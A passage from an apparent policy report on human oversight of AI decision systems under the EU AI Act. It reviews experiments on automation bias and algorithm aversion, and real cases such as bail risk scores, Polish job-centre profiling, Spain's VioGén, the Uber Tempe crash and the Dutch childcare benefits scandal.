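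The formula compares a reviewed system only with an unreviewed one, so it leaves out the option of not using the system at all. If officials working alone would get 12% of the claims wrong, a system that gets 20% wrong before review and 15% wrong after it is a bad choice, even though review reduces its errors. The EDPS would rule out some systems whatever their error rate. It argues that lawmakers should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on supervisors to correct them, and it gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example of a system to reject outright.

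## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

A supervisor who reviews an AI system's outputs can accept a wrong one out of too much trust in the system (automation bias) or reject a correct one out of too little (algorithm aversion). An organization can seldom measure how often either happens, because it doesn't know which outputs were wrong. Experimenters do know, so their results give some idea of how often supervisors catch errors and how often they reject correct outputs.

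### The Commission's study of hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI, and 477 from a "generic" one.

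The applicants came from an earlier stage of the study, in which 528 members of the public in the two countries added up as many sums as they could in five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. Both AIs used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

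Opacity hardly hindered participants in this experiment, because the screen showed a grade for each characteristic. They could see the generic AI give a man plus signs for being male and a woman minus signs for being female. The researchers had also told these participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The researchers expected people to follow the fair AI more often, but the professionals followed both equally and afterwards rated them as equally fair.

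Even when an AI recommended an applicant as strongly as it could, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were far from obedient, but even a weak influence adds up if it always favors the same group. If an AI prefers the man in every evenly matched pair of a man and a woman, and its users follow it 55% of the time, men get 55 of every 100 jobs.

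The generic AI changed whom participants chose. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The longer report finds this reversal mainly among male participants. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the shift was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias on their own. The fair AI ignored nationality, but Germans who used it still favoured Germans.

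Before choosing applicants, about 60% of participants said they preferred Germans and 51% said they preferred men, while only 17% called gender irrelevant. People who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this link was about as strong with either AI as without one. The researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair AI as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of that, but the fair AI didn't weaken the link between people's preferences and their choices either.

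The conference paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This aversion cost them money, because bankers who used the generic AI got back about 110 points for every 100 they lent, when they could have got 120 by always following it. Bankers without an AI got back 109, no better than if they had chosen at random.

That last figure means the participants had no measurable skill at the task, which limits what the study can show about catching errors. A personnel manager may be good at judging candidates without being able to predict how many sums a stranger can do in five minutes. The researchers also did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so they may have overestimated the value of the AI's advice. The findings on gender and nationality are more reliable, because participants did not have to be good at prediction to notice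 two grades on the screen and discount them.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why so few did. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge the company's guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. If so, part of the problem was the overseers' intentions, which Article 14 of the AI Act barely addresses. The interviewees also believed they could judge an individual case better than an AI, especially its "soft" aspects. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for policymakers, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

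### People with AI compared with AI alone

Other researchers had already found that people with AI advice often do worse than the AI by itself. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial. Even workers who saw a risk score were less accurate than the score itself, and they could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Seeing the score also raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The workers were not judges, who have training and more time but also heavier caseloads.

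Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Working together improved on the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, but fell short of it when the AI alone outperformed people.

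This pattern complicates the case for oversight, because it implies that a supervisor adds least, or does most damage, when the system is already better than she is. Oversight may still be useful in those cases, because the meta-analysis measured average performance, and a supervisor who prevents a few disasters but introduces many small mistakes would score badly on that measure. But the average result is evidence against an employer's expectation that review will routinely raise accuracy.

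Later trials with language models have mostly repeated the finding. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases and let some of them consult GPT-4. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did improve with AI help, but physicians and AI together were still not reliably better than the AI alone. Clinicians seem to have become better at using language models since 2024, or the models have become more useful to them, but neither change shows that clinicians catch the models' errors.

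### Deliberately wrong advice

Some researchers test whether people catch AI errors by deliberately inserting errors into the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

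Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The group with unchanged advice also named the right diagnosis first more often (90.5% of cases versus 76.1%). If the whole loss in reasoning came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include some physicians whom the errors could not have misled.

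Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the result does not show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals which suggests that flawed advice can be worse than none. Correct AI support made the professionals about ten times as likely to decide accurately, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. The review also reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check independently, which could make caseworkers less likely to catch errors in an opaque score.

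*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

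### Both failures in one experiment

Trials that only plant errors measure how often people accept wrong advice. A trial that also records how often they reject right advice can show which failure is more common. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answers. The researchers planted no errors and used the model's own mistakes.

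The physicians were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% of the time after seeing the model's answer. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. They therefore made the wrong choice in a little over a third of each kind of case. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence against blind deference, and they are right, because physicians who always deferred would never have kept their own answers.

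An overseer's employer needs slightly different figures, showing what happened to all the model's right answers and all its wrong ones. These can be calculated from the published counts.

| The model's answer | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

As reviewers, the physicians therefore corrected about 34% of the model's errors and changed about 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The correction rate is lower than 64.6% because the physician had also started out wrong in 44 of the 92 cases the model got wrong, and none of those 44 cases ended with the right answer. If the physicians had accepted every answer from the model, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. Their review removed 31 errors and added 67. By the formula for when review helps, if both kinds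 of mistake are equally harmful, reviewers this skilled would help only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and this one was wrong in 12.5% of cases.

The result shows that wrongly rejecting a model's advice can easily do more damage than wrongly accepting it, although it is the less well-known failure. A manager who had read only about automation bias would have looked at the 61 errors that got through and told the physicians to be more sceptical, which might well have increased the 67 wrong rejections. The result does not show that dermatologists should defer to the model in a clinic, because the physicians were answering multiple-choice questions and had no patient to examine.

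### Explanations

European policy documents rely on explanations more than any other remedy, but explanations have had mixed results in experiments. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had an explanation for every recommendation and still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

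The format of an AI's output seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's output, including its errors, in one of three formats.

| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
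|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points, not significant | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures only partly support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Some of the gain may come from the model, which was right more often when it wrote out its steps. The reasoning format still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right,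 but it no longer had a significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list of five possibilities did worst. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. A ranked list from a machine may give them the impression that somebody has already done this.

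Citations had the clearest effect on both failures. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported the model's answer. When physicians thought a source did, they rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones. If the model was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time when they thought a source supported it and 34% when they thought none did. If the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 92% of the time when they thought no source supported the model, but only 34.8% when they thought one did.

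The second comparison rests on only 48 decisions and wasn't randomised. The physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive, and a physician already leaning toward an answer may read its sources generously. Still, a benefits office that adds reasons to a score should expect a similar result. Caseworkers will probably accept more correct scores, but also more wrong ones that come with a plausible reason.

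### Timing, training, warnings and a second opinion

An overseer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. In an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnoses skin conditions. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. But clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement deferred to it more, most of all when it came with a written explanation.

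Delaying the AI's answer is therefore the best-supported remedy for the first failure. It requires little change to the software but more staff time, because the overseer has to work through every case herself. It may also make her reject more right answers, since she now has an opinion to defend. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they kept their own wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where the model was right. Everett and colleagues found that performance improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

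The evidence for training is weaker. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, only that it was not enough. Long practice in the job, which a course can't provide, seems to help more. In the mammogram study, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and in the dermatology study, experienced doctors deferred to wrong advice less than medical students did.

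Warnings can work if they concern the case at hand. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests, along with a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

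The overall score does not show whether these physicians rejected more wrong recommendations, accepted more right ones, or both. The traffic light was based on average ratings from three other language models, so the physicians in effect had a second opinion from those models. Such a panel may be good at spotting an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound answer, but it would help less with mistakes that language models tend to share. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, users of the generic AI were given a general warning that relying on it could lead to discrimination, yet they were as likely to follow it as the other users were to follow the fair AI.

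None of these trials added a second human reviewer, although Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric system. Two reviewers should miss fewer errors than one if they judge independently. Two radiologists who have both seen the same wrong suggestion are not independent, and the mammogram study suggests that they would often make the same mistake.

### From the experiment to the office

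Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used cases with a known right answer. The researchers needed known answers to count errors, but many cases that overseers see at work have no agreed answer.

Errors are also far more common in these experiments than in real use. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of the flawed sets of recommendations in Pakistan. Since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, overseers could catch a smaller share in an office than in the laboratory. They could also catch a larger share of some kinds of error, because an official who works with one system for years may learn which errors it tends to make, at least until an update changes them.

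Participants in these experiments know only what is in the written case, whereas a caseworker in an office can telephone the claimant. Experiments with fixed files therefore probably underestimate how well a supervisor with time to ask questions could catch errors. They are better evidence about supervisors who have only the screen and a few minutes, which may be the more common situation.

Participants in experiments also don't risk losing a patient or displeasing a manager. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the deference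 seen in experiments does not necessarily carry over into practice. However, the trial did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so it could not show whether physicians would have caught them.

### Awareness of automation bias and its reduction

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that being aware of a bias is different from being less biased. A provider could read the duty as a requirement to put a notice in the manual, which is far less than the physicians in Pakistan had. An overseer could read the notice, remember it, and still accept wrong outputs as often as before.

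An employer can also reduce automation bias without making anyone aware of it, for example by giving overseers fewer cases or by hiding the system's answer until they have recorded their own. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think Article 14's wording needlessly narrows the choice of remedies. They argue that because the article requires oversight to be effective, providers and deployers should have to adopt measures that the evidence supports, in proportion to the risk.

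The duty also falls only on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training, fatigue and accountability for decisions. Psychologists have linked all four to automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint competent overseers but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible to read Article 26 together with the article that sets out the provider's duty, so that the deployer shares the duty as far as it controls the causes. No court has ruled on this reading because the duties do not yet apply.

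Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, and the law's history does little to explain why. A provider that wants to avoid a fine has a reason to make overseers doubt the system, even when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this to protect human autonomy, because they considered human mistakes more tolerable than a shift of power to machines. This would protect the overseer's autonomy, but the harm could fall on someone else, such as an applicant who loses a job because a manager overrode a fair recommendation. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that this is a real possibility.

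One proposed remedy is for the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion. This would let the duties change as the evidence does. But the evidence is uncertain, so the duties would be too, and a provider could probably find a study to support almost any screen design.

### How an authority could test oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor can go through a checklist of measures, such as telling the overseer about automation bias, training her and providing a stop button. Or the auditor can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Checklists take little effort, but they can assume that oversight works when they are supposed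 to establish whether it does. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have met several items likely to be on such a checklist, since they had a warning, an explanation of each recommendation and complete freedom to reject it.

Asking overseers how they work cannot replace measuring what they do. In that experiment, how much people said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and only measurement can show whether oversight meets that standard.

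An authority could test whether overseers in a benefits office catch an AI system's errors by using old claims whose correct outcome a careful investigation has settled. It would mix in claims with planted errors, have the office's own overseers review them all at their usual pace, and count how many wrong scores they corrected and how many right ones they changed. A second group would judge the same claims without seeing the AI system's scores. Comparing the two groups would show whether the scores had misled the first group or the claims were hard to judge.

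The test has to be fairly large. If the overseers correct 40 of 100 wrong scores, their true catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. If they correct 8 of 20, it could be between about 20% and 60%, a range too wide to base a fine on. At a natural error rate of 5%, an auditor would need about 2,000 claims to find 100 errors. Planting errors reduces that number, but planting too many would make the overseers more watchful than usual. Spreading the planted claims over several months of ordinary work would avoid this, as long as the office could prevent letters about them from being sent.

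Such tests are expensive. Langer and colleagues note that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test. They suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test where a checklist leaves doubt. A major software update would be a good reason to test again.

An authority investigating a particular failure afterwards will have less evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because anyone can make a mistake, and that re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps in the logs. If a proper review of a file takes ten minutes and the log shows an approval every 20 seconds, an expert can conclude without an experiment that nobody was reading the files.

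For discrimination, the authority first has to decide what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that sets its own fairness standard for a hiring system, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably accept this output, and a court might agree with her, because EU discrimination law has relied less on such ratios than on the context of each case. A test that counted her decision as a missed error would measure her agreement with the provider.

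## Records and inquiries where a human was in charge

Software faults, court rotas and lawsuits sometimes show how people supervised a system at work. Unlike in laboratory studies, the cases were real and the staff answered to managers.

### A faulty score in child welfare

Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, a call worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked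 out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. They used 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction in which the worker had a real choice.

The workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had never seen, better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated, more than half of those with scores that were too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers therefore seem to have chosen the right families, although staff in the same system also decided who received services.

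The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They declined to investigate 34% of all the calls that needed a supervisor's approval to drop, and 43% of those that the fault had wrongly put in that group, a gap of only nine percentage points. Some of the 34% were probably sound decisions, since a worker also has to consider what the caller said and whether somebody has recently investigated the family.

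De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they could still open the original records and had learned to do the job without a score. New staff who have always had the tool might do worse. The screen did not show the data behind a score. Seeing that data might have helped workers find the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the records themselves. Without it, the workers corrected many scores but did not detect the fault that produced them. Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022) returned to the same fault to study what they call "corrective overrides".

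### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges in American cities often receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

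It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, for two reasons. First, a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one regardless of skill, because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned similar defendants to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how everyone below that score would have behaved.

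By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. That comes to roughly 750 extra defendants who missed court or were rearrested over the period. But the remaining 10% of judges made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm.

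The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges and in similar-looking cases, so the difference in skill seems to lie in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

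Angelova and colleagues found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to identify the best tenth reliably, even with about 600 cases per judge. It would therefore be hard to let only that group override the algorithm. An office with a dozen caseworkers would be unlikely to identify its best decision-makers more reliably.

The judges also worked in conditions that gave them little to add. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The study measures their performance only by how well they prevented misconduct, the only aim the law allowed them. A benefits official would be harder to score this way, because she has to decide what is fair as well as predict what will happen.

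Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Kentucky, Albright compared bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge, who can cite it if a released defendant commits a crime. An overseer with that protection has less reason to override a recommendation, even if her judgement is good.

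### Staff who almost never override

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups by 24 pieces of data. The group determined what help a person could get, and the third group, about 30% of the total, got very little. Clerks could reject the result, but they did so in just under one case in 100, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

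In Spain, police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. They use the score to help decide whether the woman gets occasional checks or a guard on her house. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, but they accepted it about 95% of the time, according to a New York Times investigation reported in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure.

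| Decision | Sample or scale | How often people departed from the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare calls, Allegheny County | 11,802 calls | 34% of calls flagged for investigation, 43% of those wrongly flagged | Decisions fitted the correct scores better than the displayed ones |
| Bail, a mid-Atlantic city | 37,855 cases, 62 judges | 18% | Misconduct 2.4 points higher than under the algorithm |
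| Help for the unemployed, Poland | Job centres in almost 350 towns and cities | Just under 1% | Accuracy of overrides unknown; the government decided to abolish the system |
| Police protection, Spain | Over 100,000 active cases in November 2024 | About 5% | Accuracy of overrides unknown; some women rated low-risk were murdered |

A low override rate does not by itself prove that staff are rubber-stamping. Suppose 1% of the Polish profiles were wrong, and clerks corrected 90% of those and wrongly changed one in 1,000 of the rest. They would have been excellent overseers while overriding only about 1% of all profiles. If instead 30% of the profiles were wrong and clerks corrected only 3% of those, the override rate would also be about 1%. The American judges overrode far more often and mostly made things worse.

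The override rate also misses some of what staff do. Polish clerks had to match each person's answer about their main obstacle to work with one of 22 options. A clerk who chose an option to get a particular profile would have changed the result without it being counted as an override.

Other evidence from Poland suggests that staff were rubber-stamping the profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider the result and feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. According to the EDPS, some local managers forbade overrides. In some offices, though, the profile was only one part of a wider assessment. But 44% of job centres told the government that profiling was useless in their daily work, so it is hard to believe that staff agreed with 99% of the profiles. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same staff, attributes the quality of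 their oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as to the psychological limits that earlier research had stressed.

The law gave the people being profiled no right to learn how the system had classified them, to challenge the result or to ask for a human decision. A digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, had to go to court to obtain some of the details. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government, not parliament, had decided what data the scheme could use. The scoring rule was simple enough to publish, so it was opaque because it was kept secret, not because of machine learning.

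The Spanish figure is harder to interpret. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the program's accuracy as between 0.658 and 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. This is roughly the chance that a case with further violence scores higher than a case without it. That leaves a lot of room for error, but an officer with no training in domestic violence may have nothing better to go on. Few officers had such training, and budget cuts had largely eliminated the teams of psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors that the law required.

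The murders do not settle the question either. A leaked document showed that of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their abuser, 14 had a low or unspecified risk rating. About 85% of active cases had a low rating in 2024. If the share was similar ten years earlier, a score unrelated to murder would have put about 13 of the 15 women in that group. The leaked figures therefore suggest that VioGén was nearly useless for predicting murder. They do not show that officers could have done better, because only about one in 10,000 women who report abuse are later killed. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has advised VioGén from the beginning, believes it should be judged on how well it predicts new assaults instead.

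When one official defers to a rating, the next may do the same. In February 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats from her husband, which she had recorded, and the police rated her risk as low. A judge relied partly on that rating when he refused to bar the husband from seeing their two daughters. The husband killed them seven months later. Each official could treat the rating as someone else's considered judgement. The women being rated were poorly placed to object, since only 35% knew their score, according to Eticas.

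Spain has mostly responded by changing the software. A version introduced in 2019 calculates the risk of murder separately, and the one announced in January 2025 can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk.

### The test-car death in Tempe

Official investigations can show what an overseer knew and when, but not how often supervision works, because they begin after something has gone wrong.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system had no instructions for pedestrians outside marked crossings and kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. *Blind Spot* explains that each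 change reset the system's record of her movement, so it did not recognise that she was walking into the car's path.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gently. The system alerted the operator a second later, when the car was travelling at 40 miles an hour and was less than four metres from the point of impact.

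All four properties played a part. The car was driving itself, it met a situation its makers had not provided for, and several design choices, each made for a reason, combined to make it drive on. The operator could see the road but had no warning that the system was not handling the situation correctly. She had a steering wheel and a brake and could have intervened, but she was watching a video on her phone.

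In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports, and its self-driving unit had neither a separate safety division nor a formal safety plan.

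The operator did not meet the condition for supervision that Sterz and colleagues call self-control, and Uber had made that failure more likely. A second operator might have told her to put her phone away. Better software would have helped more. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

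In the Netherlands, officials decided on childcare benefit, and a computer model mainly determined which applicants they looked at. From 2013 the tax authority used the model, which learned from past cases, to score applications for risk, and staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewers received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

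A reviewer could ask for documents, approve the claim or stop the payments, but she could not tell whether the model had picked the family for a good reason. A reviewer who receives a file marked as high-risk, with no reason given, tends to look for fraud until she finds something irregular. The system was opaque and changed as it learned, but it had little autonomy because a person made every final decision.

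Under the rules, if parents had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution, the authority could then demand back everything they had received for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

Humans remained in control of the algorithm. Officials had also cut off whole groups of parents, without using the model, because they used the same childminding agency. The highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the repayment rules until 2019. The overseers failed partly because they could not see how the model worked, but mostly because they too were suspicious of the families it flagged and the rules required them to act on that suspicion. A clearer explanation of each score would not have changed those rules, but it might have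 shown reviewers or a journalist that nationality was among the factors.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed in a similar way with much simpler technology. A program compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and the authorities sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them without proper review because management set targets for the number sent. The staff had the power and the understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their employer rewarded them for letting it through.

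### The Amsterdam ruling on symbolic review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's closure of the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. The drivers argued that these were automated decisions, which would give them the right to human intervention under data-protection law. Uber replied that specialist staff in Kraków reviewed such cases and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted Uber's argument in 2021.

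The appeal court found that the human part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The standard messages the drivers received did not say what they were accused of doing. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to avoid giving any explanation.

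The opacity in this case was largely Uber's choice. The reviewers may have been able to see a good deal, and they formally had the power to overrule the software. But the court could not tell whether they ever did, and Uber had to prove that their review was real. Other employers that keep no record of how their overseers work may also lose in court, even if the overseers work well.

The ruling also shows why counting reviewers is not enough. Two people who look at the same screen and never hear from the driver have no more information than one. European data-protection guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". But *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data-protection authority put out for comment, acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes oversight meaningful.

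### False assurance and misplaced blame

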